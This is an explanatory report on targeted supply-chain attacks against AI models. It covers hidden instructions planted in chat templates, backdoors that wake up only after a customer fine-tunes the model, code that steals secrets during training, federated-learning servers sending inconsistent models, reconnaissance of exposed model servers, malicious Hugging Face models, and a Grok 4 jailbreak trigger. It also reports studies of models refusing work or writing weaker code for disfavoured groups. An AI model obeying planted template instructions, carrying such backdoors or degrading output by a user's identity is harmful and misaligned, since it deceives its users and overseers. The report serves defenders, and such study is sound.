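A chat template can change a model's answers to every prompt without altering the model's weights. A language model receives its input as one continuous text, so the software around it has to combine the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies, with markers to show who wrote what. The chat template contains the rules for doing this. It usually comes with the model, and the software applies it every time someone sends a message.

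Anyone who can edit the template can add a sentence that the user never sees, such as an instruction to recommend a certain supplier. Templates can also contain conditions, so the sentence might appear only when a conversation mentions a particular company. The model treats the sentence as part of its ordinary instructions. This works like a prompt injection repeated with every message.

An attacker can edit the template without training data or special hardware. Changing the developer's public files would affect everyone who downloads them, so an attacker targeting one company would edit the copy on that company's server. If the template is a separate file, a hash of the weights will still match, and a tester who loads those weights with the standard template will find nothing wrong. The customer can detect the tampering by hashing every file in the package and reading the template, which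 is usually short enough for a programmer to review.

Libraries of ready-made system prompts have a similar weakness. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that a compromised library could pass hidden instructions to every agent that uses its prompts.

### When the customer adapts the model

Fine-tuning on a customer's own data produces a model that nobody else has, so the customer can't compare it with another customer's copy or check it against the developer's hash. If a host does the training, its staff could alter the data or the finished file. Customers who do the training themselves still depend on the base model and any outside data or code they use.

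*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that stays dormant until the customer adapts the base model. The paper studies image classifiers adapted through visual prompt learning, a method that needs little computation. The customer leaves the downloaded model unchanged and learns a border of pixels to add to every picture, which steers the model towards a new task. The attacker prepares for this by imitating the customer's step on similar pictures while tampering with the model. The backdoor activates only when a picture has both the learned border and a trigger, a small white square in the corner.

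Yang and colleagues tested three base models on three tasks: recognising everyday objects, reading house numbers and classifying land in satellite images. The table gives results for one model, ResNet50. An attack succeeds when the model puts a picture with the white square into the category the attacker chose.

| Customer's task | Attack success, clean model | Attack success, tampered model | Accuracy on normal pictures, clean model | Accuracy on normal pictures, tampered model |
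|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 12.4% | 98.7% | 51.6% | 91.0% |
| House numbers | 23.0% | 99.2% | 57.9% | 93.2% |
| Satellite images | 10.7% | 96.9% | 75.7% | 95.5% |

The tampered model was much better at the customer's task than the clean one, because the attacker had also trained it on normal examples of that task. A customer choosing between the two on accuracy would pick the tampered model. The one warning sign was that the model's accuracy on ImageNet, the large picture collection used for its original training, fell from 76.2 to about 72 per cent. A customer could repeat that test and compare the result with the published figure.

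In another test, Yang and colleagues added the white square to pictures but left out the learned border. The attack then succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time, the same rate as with a clean model. This is why scanning the base model before adapting it gives little assurance. Yang and colleagues also tried six published defences, and Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* summarises the results. Neural Cleanse and ABS rated all six poisoned models as clean. A third defence caught the largest models but missed most of the others, and a fourth suppressed the backdoor but left the model too damaged to use.

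The attacker needs a rough idea of what the customer will do with the model. When Yang and colleagues prepared a smaller model, ResNet18, with a different collection of everyday pictures, the attack still succeeded 97.6 per cent of the time. When they used photographs of faces instead, it succeeded 79.3 per cent of the time, but the adapted model classified only 11.5 per cent of normal pictures correctly. That is close to guessing among ten categories, and a customer would reject such a model. The 79.3 per cent may also be partly due to the broken model giving the attacker's answer to many pictures whether or not they contain the square.

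*BadBone* assumes the customer gets the base model from the attacker and follows the attacker's advice on matching old categories to new ones. A customer who gets the model from its original developer and checks the hash avoids the attack, unless the developer is the attacker. The experiments covered only image classifiers, so they don't show whether language models would inherit a backdoor in the same way.

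Training in-house doesn't remove the risk either, because some models come with their own program code. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes tampered code that searches the customer's data during fine-tuning for random-looking secrets, such as passwords or access keys. The code then trains the model to reveal them in response to a trigger. Earlier attacks that relied on tampered weights had trouble capturing such strings. This attack works with genuine weights, so checking their hash doesn't detect it. The customer has to review the code or use a trusted implementation.

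### Updates and running servers

A customer that carefully checks its first copy of a model can still receive a tampered update. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that two releases of Microsoft's software for building agents contained malicious code. The code stole credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and GitHub's automation service whenever Python started. This was an attack on software, not on a model, and everyone who installed those releases got the same code. However, an intruder could use stolen credentials to enter one company's cloud storage and replace its model. Staying on a version that the customer has already checked, and testing each update before installing it, would reduce the risk.

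When a company rents access to a model, the host knows which account sent each request and decides which model answers it. An insider or intruder at the host could therefore send one customer's requests to a tampered model and everyone else's to the normal one. The customer has no model file to check for tampering.

An attacker can also switch a customer's model at a gateway, a program that passes requests from a company's applications to one or more models. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks on exposed AI systems, including a gateway called LiteLLM. The attacks it describes include stealing credentials and mining cryptocurrency but not switching models, though an intruder who controls a gateway has the access needed to do so. Keeping gateways off the open internet makes them harder to break into, and attestation can give the customer evidence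 of which model a server has loaded.

### Different models for different participants

The clearest research example of targeted delivery comes from federated learning, in which many phones, hospitals or other participants train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a central server sends out the model's current parameters, and each participant trains the model on its own data and returns an update, which the server uses to adjust the parameters. An update can reveal a lot about the data used to produce it, so some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of all the updates.

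Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that a dishonest server can get round this protection by sending different parameters to different participants in the same round. In their simpler attack, the target gets the genuine model. Everyone else gets a model with parts disabled, so that training finds nothing to adjust and each update is zero. The sum that reaches the server is then

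0 + … + 0 + Δ(target) + 0 + … + 0 = Δ(target),

where Δ(target) is the target's update. The cryptography has worked correctly, but the server now has one participant's update and can use it to reconstruct approximate copies of that participant's training pictures. The attack takes one round and works with any number of participants. The server could pick its target by network address.

The victim in this attack has the genuine copy, so it would find nothing wrong however closely it examined the file. All the evidence is in the other participants' copies. Those participants could notice that their updates were zero, and Pasquini and colleagues suggest that they should then refuse to continue.

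The second attack is harder to notice. The server gives the target a model in which two parameters react only to a particular picture or kind of data, and gives everyone else one in which those two parameters never produce an update. If the sum contains an update for them, the target probably has that data. In tests on three picture collections, the attack never missed a picture that was present. It was about 99 per cent accurate when participants trained on up to 128 pictures at a time, and above 96 per cent in the worst case. The false alarms came from pictures that resembled the one the server was looking for.

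Both attacks steal information and do nothing to make the target's model give bad answers. They are good evidence that a server can choose who receives which model, but they don't test whether a victim would notice bad answers.

Pasquini and colleagues propose that participants compare hashes of the parameters they received and stop if any differ. Participants would have to sign the hashes, because their messages normally pass through the server, which could otherwise change them. Comparing hashes can add a round of communication, which is awkward when the participants are phones that keep going offline.

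The other control builds the comparison into secure aggregation. Each pair of participants shares a secret, from which both compute the same random mask, *m*. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so that the masks cancel in the sum:

(*v*₁ + *m*) + (*v*₂ − *m*) = *v*₁ + *v*₂.

If the participants compute the mask *m* from both the secret and the parameters they received, different parameters produce different masks. The masks then don't cancel, so the server gets a meaningless number. This requires no extra round.

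Later protocols have adopted both ideas. *Flamingo* (2023) uses a hash of the received model when calculating the masks, without adding overhead. In *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), several intermediate servers pass on a short authentication code for the model, and participants withdraw if the codes differ. *NOMAI* (2026) divides the computation among committees, which must confirm that they all have the same weights before they begin. Yet *No More Guessing* (2026), a newer attack, still assumes that participants use whatever parameters the server sends without checking them.

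The controls that Pasquini and colleagues propose also require participants to have reliable public keys for one another. These controls are much harder to apply to asynchronous training, in which participants work at their own pace and may legitimately have different versions of the model. The researchers left that case as an open problem.

Checking that all copies match does not help when the server gives everyone the same bad model. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) had a server fine-tune the shared model just before its final release, so that it advertised a chosen business, such as a clinic, when a trigger phrase appeared. The attack succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time, with little loss of quality on other questions. The server had no direct access to the participants' data, but reconstructed enough of it from 5 to 20 per cent of their updates. Pasquini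 and colleagues mention a variant of federated learning in which participants verify the combined update and compute the new parameters themselves, which would block the server's final fine-tuning.

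## What would an attacker need to know about the target, and where is it exposed?

The operator of a federated learning server can identify the participants because they connect to it. An outsider targeting one company must first learn about that company, and what they need to know depends on how the attack is designed.

For targeted delivery, the attacker needs to know which model the target runs, its version and format, and how it is delivered. A substitute built on the wrong version may fail to load, or behave so differently that staff notice. This information only has to be correct on the day the attacker swaps the model file. It goes out of date when the target changes models, but each change also brings a new file that someone could replace.

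For targeted activation, the attacker needs a lasting sign that singles out the target. An attacker who poisons training data chooses the sign before the developer trains the model, perhaps months before the target uses the model, and can't correct the sign afterwards. The exact wording of a system prompt, for example, may change in that time.

In both designs, the harm depends on what the target lets the model do, and when. The altered speech model that output a request for a $5,000 transfer was dangerous because the agent reading its transcripts could move money. Weak code does more damage if it arrives just before a release, when reviewers are short of time.

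| Information | Why it matters | Where outsiders may find it | How to expose less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, version and file format | Helps an attacker prepare a convincing substitute | Model pages, technical blogs, job advertisements, open servers, a chatbot's answers | Leave versions out of publicity and close open servers |
| Download site, host or gateway | Shows which route to attack | Public configuration files, case studies, suppliers' records | Keep configuration private and approve case studies |
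| Project names, module names and coding style | Can act as a trigger | Public code, leaked system prompts | Keep internal names out of public code |
| Voices of senior staff | Can act as a trigger in a speech model | Interviews, results calls, conference talks | Hard to limit, so require a second check on spoken orders |
| The model's tools and permissions | Decide what a payload can achieve | Agent configuration files, open servers | Publish no configuration and grant few permissions |
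| Release dates and payment runs | Show when harm would be greatest | Announcements, public calendars | Keep internal schedules private |
| Names of account administrators | Give the attacker someone to deceive | Suppliers' records, social media | Register accounts under a role, such as "AI operations" |

### What organisations publish about themselves

A defender can compare this inventory with *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. In the July 2026 edition, the entry on reconnaissance covers gathering details of a victim's AI capabilities and research, partly to tailor attacks to the models the victim uses. It lists sources such as research papers, company blogs, app stores and the victim's own websites.

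MITRE also grades the evidence for each technique. It rates mining technical blogs as only "feasible" and searching a victim's websites as "demonstrated". It gives scanning a victim's systems and collecting its public AI files the top grade, "realized", meaning attackers have used them in real incidents. The grades cover attacks on AI systems of every kind, so they don't show that anyone has used these techniques to prepare a targeted compromise.

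Public model pages can reveal the design underlying an organisation's model, because organisations often train an open-source model further on their own data. MITRE points out that an attacker who knows this design can build a more realistic stand-in and test an attack on it. A company that publishes a fine-tuned model can leave out which of its products use the model.

Agent configuration files, which MITRE added to the catalogue in April 2026, can be even more revealing. They may contain the system prompt, the agent's tools and sometimes its passwords. This could give an attacker a sign that identifies the organisation and a list of what a payload could do there. When organisations clean up public repositories, they should look for these files first, including in older saved versions, and replace any passwords they find.

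MITRE's related entry, *Search Open Websites/Domains*, covers searching news sites and social media for the software a victim uses. Job advertisements and suppliers' case studies can reveal the same facts. An advertisement for an engineer with experience of a named model on a named cloud service suggests which model the employer uses and through which channel. The employer could ask for experience with "open-weight language models" instead, though this might attract fewer suitable applicants. Case studies are harder to control because the supplier wants the publicity, but the customer can insist on approving the text.

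A company used to have some protection when facts about it were scattered, because somebody had to find and combine them. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) describes attackers using AI services to do this. For example, APT42, an Iranian espionage group, used language models to search for official email addresses. A company reviewing what it publishes should therefore consider what an attacker could learn from all its pages together.

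Recordings of executives are the hardest item to withdraw. The attack on Judi Dench's voice needed only two minutes of real speech, and a chief executive may speak for longer than that in one interview.

### Identifying the model behind an application

A public chatbot can reveal which model a company uses, even if the company keeps that choice secret. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) trained a classifier to recognise models from their answers. They simulated applications built on 42 model versions, with varied system prompts and degrees of randomness. Some applications also looked up documents or reasoned step by step. They tested the classifier on applications with different settings from those in the training data.

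The classifier identified the right version 95.3 per cent of the time with eight questions and about 90 per cent of the time with three. Accuracy averaged 81.2 per cent when a model was left out of the training and the tool had only a stored profile of its answers. The lower figure is the better guide to practice, because users would keep adding new models without retraining the tool.

The method was least accurate on Llama 3 70B, at about 85 per cent, mainly because it confused the model with close relatives such as Smaug, a fine-tuned version of it. A company's private fine-tune might therefore look like its base model. An attacker would then learn which base to imitate, but not what the finished file contains or where the company downloaded it. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and Pasquini and colleagues did not test applications run by anyone else, so accuracy on current commercial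 systems could be quite different.

Hiding which model an application uses is probably impractical when people can question it. Pasquini and colleagues tried a defence that altered the answers to two revealing kinds of question. The attacker's accuracy in identifying the model fell by more than half, but recovered when the attacker switched to other kinds. Sets of 30 everyday requests, such as summarising a paragraph, could identify the model with about 90 per cent accuracy, and an application that refused those requests would be useless. *Invisible Traces* (2025) also found that answers to generic prompts can reveal the underlying model. A company can still restrict access to tools that the public doesn't need, so that outsiders have no answers to study.

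### Model servers on the open internet

Ollama is a popular free program for running open-weight models on one's own machine. By default, only that machine can reach it, but changing one setting can open it to the internet. Ollama doesn't require a login, so anyone who finds an exposed server can read its list of models.

Estimates of the number of open servers vary widely. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 over 293 days. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reported 12,000 in February, and Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) estimated about 300,000 in May. The security company Rapid7 found 7,675 on 10 November, according to Cornelißen's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026). The SentinelLABS figure is a running total in which 36 per cent of servers appeared only once and about 23,000 produced most of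 the activity. This explains part of the variation, but Cyera's estimate is still far above the others.

Not all of these servers belong to companies. SentinelLABS found 56 per cent of the servers it counted on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home broadband. LeakIX argues that the servers are cloud deployments and not hobbyists' machines, but the four largest hosting networks it names account for only about a third of its total. An attacker would still have to work out which server, if any, belongs to the intended victim.

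A company with an open server can be seriously exposed. LeakIX found proprietary fine-tuned models among those listed, and a model's name may hint at its owner or purpose. More than 48 per cent of the servers in the SentinelLABS study advertised that their models could call outside tools, which would help an attacker plan a payload. Some also showed their system prompts. Cyera found a flaw in Ollama that could leak system prompts and users' messages from a server's memory to someone who had not logged in.

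An open server can also let strangers load, copy or create models. According to Cornelißen, Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers it examined, or 54.8 per cent. On 1,817 of them, someone had loaded a model from a numerical internet address instead of a named site. Some of these entries may be left over from security testing. GreyNoise's *Threat actors actively targeting LLMs* describes a campaign, probably by researchers, that used Ollama's download function to make servers contact outside addresses. An unfamiliar model in the list shows that a stranger could add one, but not that anyone altered the model the owner uses.

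Much of the traffic to decoy AI servers is an attempt to find out what they are running. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports that 14 decoys received 426,832 requests in four weeks. About three quarters were inventory requests, such as requests for model lists and version checks, and only about 6 per cent of the visiting addresses asked a model to generate anything. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* recorded about 31,000 reads of model lists from about 1,000 addresses between February and June 2026. In the GreyNoise study, two addresses opened 80,469 sessions in 11 days to find out which of more than 73 models would answer.

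These scans reached decoys that belonged to no real business, so they weren't aimed at a chosen victim. In IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026), Didier Stevens, an incident handler at the security institute SANS, says the people running such scans want to use open models, not necessarily exploit them. Bob Rudis of GreyNoise thinks the resulting lists could help brokers who sell access. If brokers trade the lists, an attacker interested in one company might be able to buy them.

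AI products other than Ollama are also exposed. In July 2026, Censys found nearly 268,000 internet-facing systems running any of 44 AI products, up 63 per cent in nine months (Sabin, 2026, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*). Nearly 114,000 ran n8n, which connects AI agents to other software. Censys did not establish how many of these systems an attacker could break into.

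This source is comparatively easy to close. Zenity Labs recommends keeping model servers on a private network, requiring a login even to read the model list, and limiting how often requests can be made. GreyNoise also advises accepting models only from trusted registries, which would block one way of delivering a tampered model to a chosen target.

### What suppliers know about their customers

A customer's own precautions don't protect the records that its suppliers keep. In November 2025, an intruder copied data from Mixpanel, a company that analysed visits to the website where developers manage their use of OpenAI's models. The breach began with a deceptive text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025). OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists what the data may have included:

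- names and email addresses on the accounts
- approximate location, down to the city
- operating system and browser
- the websites that had referred the visitor
- organisation or user IDs.

OpenAI said the intruder did not obtain prompts, answers, records of API use, passwords, access keys or payment details. In December it clarified that the breach also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users who had sent help requests or logged in to the developer site.

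An attacker could use this data to link an organisation to OpenAI and identify a person who used its account. It would not show which model the organisation used, what for, or with what permissions. The attacker might learn those details by deceiving an administrator, and OpenAI warned customers to expect phishing. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, which many customers had probably never heard of before it lost their details.

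The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, advises organisations to identify their suppliers and subcontractors, consider who can see their data and model inventory, and put security requirements in contracts. A customer could use such a contract to limit what a supplier records and which subcontractors receive those records.

Many customers would first have to find out who their suppliers are. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 2026) reports that 78 per cent of workshop participants said their organisation had only limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The survey had 18 respondents from 13 organisations, so the percentage is at best a rough indication. Still, a supplier may know more about a customer's AI systems than the customer's own security team.

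### How much secrecy helps

Secrecy is most useful against an outsider who has to get the details right the first time. A file prepared for the wrong version may fail, and a backdoor set to respond to the wrong identifying detail may never activate or may affect people other than the target. Keeping versions, internal names and permissions private makes such mistakes more likely and usually takes little effort.

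An attacker can also guess which models a target uses. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families on every measure in the SentinelLABS study, and 48 per cent of servers had models in the same compressed format. An attacker who prepared for the most common combinations would often be right about the exposed servers, though companies' private servers may differ. Triggers are even easier to guess. A bank can hide its system prompt, but anyone would expect the prompt to contain the bank's name, so removing the name does more good than hiding the prompt.

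Too much secrecy can hinder defence. A customer that won't reveal which version it runs will find it hard to compare its file's hash with another customer's. Its security staff also need a complete inventory, even if few other people should see it.

Secrecy offers almost no protection against a cloud host, whose systems handle every request and system prompt. A dishonest employee with access to those systems could learn the route and the trigger without reconnaissance. The customer has more control over permissions. If a payment needs approval from a person who checks the details independently of the model, even an insider who knows everything in the inventory can't complete the payment through the model alone.

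## Has a targeted compromise been found in use?

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a case of someone backdooring a model's weights to harm a named organisation. The closest known cases lack evidence of intent or had no particular victim. However, an attacker could learn most of what a targeted compromise requires.

To prove a targeted compromise, investigators would have to show that the model's output got worse, that the change depended on the target's identity and disappeared when someone else made the same request, and that somebody intended it. Evidence of intent might include training data written for the purpose, a list of targets or a record of who replaced a file.

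| Case | Worse output? | Depends on the target's identity? | Evidence of intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 writing weaker code for groups out of favour in Beijing | Reported, but one attempt to repeat it failed | Reported for groups, with no results for single organisations | None |
| Qwen3-Coder writing weaker code for the US government | Reported by one company | Reported | None |
| Five malicious models on the hosting site Hugging Face | Yes | No | Yes |
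| Grok 4 dropping its safeguards at the text "!Pliny" | Yes | No, since anyone could type it | None |
| Grok 4 looking up Elon Musk's opinions | Altered, for some political questions | Only for the person favoured | xAI denied it |
| Tampered updates of ordinary software (ASUS, CCleaner, Notepad++) | Yes, though no AI model was involved | Yes | Yes |

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none has happened. Banerjee points out that the public never hears about the most successful sabotage operations, because victims dislike publicity and attackers have no reason to seek it.

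### Weaker code for Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is the most detailed study of a released model that seems to treat some customers worse. The US security company tested DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It ran the weights directly, so no filter in DeepSeek's app or online service could affect the results.

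The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography, and added a description of the customer to the system prompt. One version asked for code "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They combined each task with 121 versions of the system prompt, including one with no description, to make 6,050 different prompts. They sent each prompt to each model five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. The descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not have affected how secure the code was.

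An AI judge scored every answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human scored 85 randomly chosen answers as a check, and the judge was 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time when the customer was not described, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43 per cent, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50 per cent. CrowdStrike also reports that mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code.

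When asked to write code to handle PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1 put passwords or similar secrets directly in the code. The code was not valid PHP, but it came with a claim that it followed "PayPal's best practices". When the request did not mention Tibet, the model completed the same task securely. In a follow-up test, it built a working website for a Uyghur community but left the administrators' page open to anyone. CrowdStrike repeated this request several times and found severe flaws every time. A similar request for a football fan club produced milder flaws, though CrowdStrike gives no figures for that comparison.

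DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases. Its written reasoning sometimes described the group as sensitive and then contained a plan for the whole program, but ended in a one-line refusal. The researchers had bypassed DeepSeek's online filters, so this behaviour must come from the weights. The refusals are the study's clearest sign that the customer's identity affects the model's output, but a customer can see a refusal and use another model. The weaker code would do more harm because the customer may not notice it, though the evidence for it is less convincing.

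### What 250 answers can support

Each configuration produced 250 answers, so the 27.2 per cent for Tibet represents 68 vulnerable answers. The baseline figure would be 47 or 48 if it also came from 250 answers. Under a simple test that treats every answer as independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3 per cent of the time.

That would be fairly persuasive if CrowdStrike had made only one comparison. With 120 configurations to compare with the baseline, about six would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold even if the descriptions had no effect. A strict correction would require a probability below about 1 in 2,400, and the Tibet result is above that. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects CrowdStrike of choosing its most striking results and asks what happened with Taiwan, Hong Kong and Tibet in other contexts.

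The full data could make a much stronger case. CrowdStrike's list of descriptions contains 13 named organisations, 12 general contexts (counting "none") and 9 geopolitical options (also counting "none"). The total of 121 fits a design in which the named organisations appeared alone and the researchers combined everything else:

13 + (12 × 9) = 121.

If so, Tibet appeared in 12 configurations, which produced 3,000 answers in total. A consistent rise across all 12 would be hard to explain by chance. CrowdStrike reports that several descriptions had statistically significant effects, but it has not published these combined rates or explained how it accounted for the number of comparisons.

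The 13 named organisations are the most relevant to targeted compromise. They included CrowdStrike itself, three other US security companies and a large pharmaceutical company. CrowdStrike published no results for any of them, so its study provides evidence about how DeepSeek-R1 treats groups and regions, but not about whether the model treats a single company differently.

The judge's errors probably don't explain the gap, because random mistakes would tend to make a real difference look smaller. But the judge could have created a false difference by marking code more harshly when it mentioned Tibet, and 85 human-scored answers are too few to rule this out for each of 121 configurations.

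Small samples have misled researchers making political comparisons of this kind before. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) compared how often models refused questions sensitive in China and matching questions about other subjects. With 8 questions of each kind, the Chinese model Kimi K2 showed a gap of 88 percentage points, which fell to 9 with 32 questions. The gap for one version of DeepSeek V3 fell from 75 points to slightly below zero. CrowdStrike used far more answers but was also looking for a far smaller effect.

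### Sabotage or side effect?

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to comply. The model might then have learned to associate Uyghurs or Falun Gong with bad things in general, including bad code. This would be an example of what researchers call emergent misalignment, in which training in one narrow area makes a model behave badly in others.

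An experiment by Dubiński and colleagues makes an accidental trigger more plausible. They fine-tuned another DeepSeek model, V3.1, on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. The model seemed well behaved in standard tests, but gave harmful answers to general questions when the system prompt mentioned coding. It did so more often when the training data contained more insecure code. However, they did not test whether political training can make a model write worse code, as CrowdStrike's explanation requires.

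Others have drawn stronger conclusions from the results. FDD (2025), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, describes a combined threat of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage" from China's open-source models. The Republican congressman Darin LaHood, whom Uren quotes, took the study as proof that the Chinese Communist Party will use any tool against US security. Neither adds evidence about what DeepSeek's engineers intended.

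### Attempts to repeat the result

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, describes a small team's failure to reproduce the effect using several approaches, one of which had the model work for an industrial company tied to Falun Gong. The team's AI judge rated 85 per cent of the answers as vulnerable even without a political trigger, compared with CrowdStrike's 19 per cent, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. The team had no security background and lacked many details of CrowdStrike's method, so its failure lowers confidence in CrowdStrike's result but does not refute it.

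The closest test on newer models is *What's in America's Code?*, in which the US defence contractor Booz Allen compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026. Booz Allen asked the models for code with and without saying that the customer was a US government agency. It also measured how often they refused US government tasks on subjects sensitive in China, such as an app for Chinese whistleblowers. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* lists the refusal rates by model.

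| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government customer | Refusal rate on China-related tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

The results for DeepSeek's newer model barely changed, so these figures give little support to CrowdStrike's result for DeepSeek itself. The Qwen3-Coder figure is much larger but comes from a single experiment. According to Booz Allen's technical appendix, only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs received a vulnerability score, because the models refused so many requests. If the scored runs were spread evenly over the five models and 27 customer descriptions, each combination would have seven or eight. With samples that small, changes of 5 or 20 per cent could easily be due to chance. The appendix also states that every Chinese model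 refused the China-related tasks "in all cases", which contradicts DeepSeek's refusal rate of 8 per cent.

It is also unclear which copies of the models Booz Allen tested. Its report mentions both online services and local copies, but a representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online. If so, the effect could have come from the service rather than the weights.

Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. Help Net Security notes that the company also sells AI evaluation services, so it could profit from the alarm. Two outside experts disagreed about the study when Fox News asked them. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London thought the evidence was too thin to support the study's causal claims. He also thought the prompts were unnatural, since a real official would be unlikely to announce an employer that way. Lennart Heim, an independent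 researcher, found the study credible but thought deliberate triggers were "pretty implausible" and the difference in security was probably small. Heim also answered the objection about unnatural prompts by pointing out that coding agents read whole code bases, where a licence notice at the top of a file often names the company or agency that owns it.

*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) studied other models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemini 2.5, and found no systematic pattern in how the security of their code varied with the type of user described. GPT-OSS-120B's code had between 34 and 71 security issues per type of user, so comparing only the two extremes would make it seem that some users get code twice as bad.

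Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on a much larger scale in *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, using 30.7 million programs from seven Western models. They told the models to take on an identity, such as someone from one of 112 countries, and checked whether the code changed. Country seemed to matter more than gender or occupation in 12 of 14 comparisons. The researchers shuffled the identity labels 1,000 times to see how much variation chance alone would produce. In the median comparison, the differences between countries were no larger than in the shuffled data. They did not measure security or test any Chinese model, so their results don't contradict CrowdStrike's. Applying the same shuffling to CrowdStrike's 121 configurations would show how much of the variation is noise.

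Some differences in a model's answers depend on the topic or the host, not the customer. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the Chinese provider of Kimi K2.5 repeatedly cut off an agent's answers with an "unknown error" when they touched on subjects such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers on China-sensitive topics differed from those of a group of mostly Western models, but that answers from the copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. Nothing suggests that either host was targeting particular customers, but two customers who believe they are using the same model can get different answers.

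### Malicious models in circulation

Attackers publish tampered models, but the known ones were aimed at anyone who downloaded them. On 26 November 2026, the security site Malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day. Despite the title, the number of victims is unknown, because one person can download a model several times and a download doesn't always lead to an infection.

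Two of the models, which accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, had a Windows spying program attached to the end of the model file, in a part that the software running the model does not read. A few days after uploading them, the attacker changed their chat templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command that started the hidden program if the user ran it. People who had downloaded the files earlier had the program but not the altered template. In the other three models, a phrase that begins many ordinary questions triggered an instruction in the template for any agent with the necessary permissions to download and run a script.

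Other outlets have confirmed parts of this account. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. It also found a copy still available from Ollama's model library, with 173 downloads and a hash that matched one of the malicious files. KIberblick did not analyse the program and relied on Malspark's description of what it does.

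The attackers clearly meant to do harm, but they don't seem to have singled anyone out. The spying program stole browser passwords, went after cryptocurrency wallets and used idle computers to mine cryptocurrency. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that neither account has a known link to an established hacking group. The attackers used "uncensored" versions of popular models as bait, and these appeal to hobbyists as much as to companies.

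Malspark checked for suspicious templates and extra data in the files, so a model with a backdoor in its weights and a clean template would have passed. The figure of five in 3.27 million is therefore not an estimate of how many models contain backdoors.

Two other cases from that autumn also involved malware, with no known backdoor in the weights. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports fake copies of the Qwen2 model that mined cryptocurrency, one of which contained no neural network. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model, made by an AI agent, that stole login details. The malware first ran on the machine that had built it and published the operator's keys. JFrog, the security company that discovered the case, found no sign of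 a real victim.

### Two oddities in Grok 4

A commercial model can pick up something like a backdoor from public text without anyone planning it. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous security researcher, publishes jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules. According to Banerjee, xAI trained Grok 4 on posts from the social network X full of this material, and afterwards the text "!Pliny" was enough to remove the model's safeguards. Banerjee knows of no evidence that Pliny planned this.

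The text worked for anyone who typed it, so it wasn't aimed at anyone in particular. The case still suggests that someone without access to the developer's systems can turn a name into a trigger in a widely used model just by posting publicly. But Banerjee's account is brief and gives no measurements.

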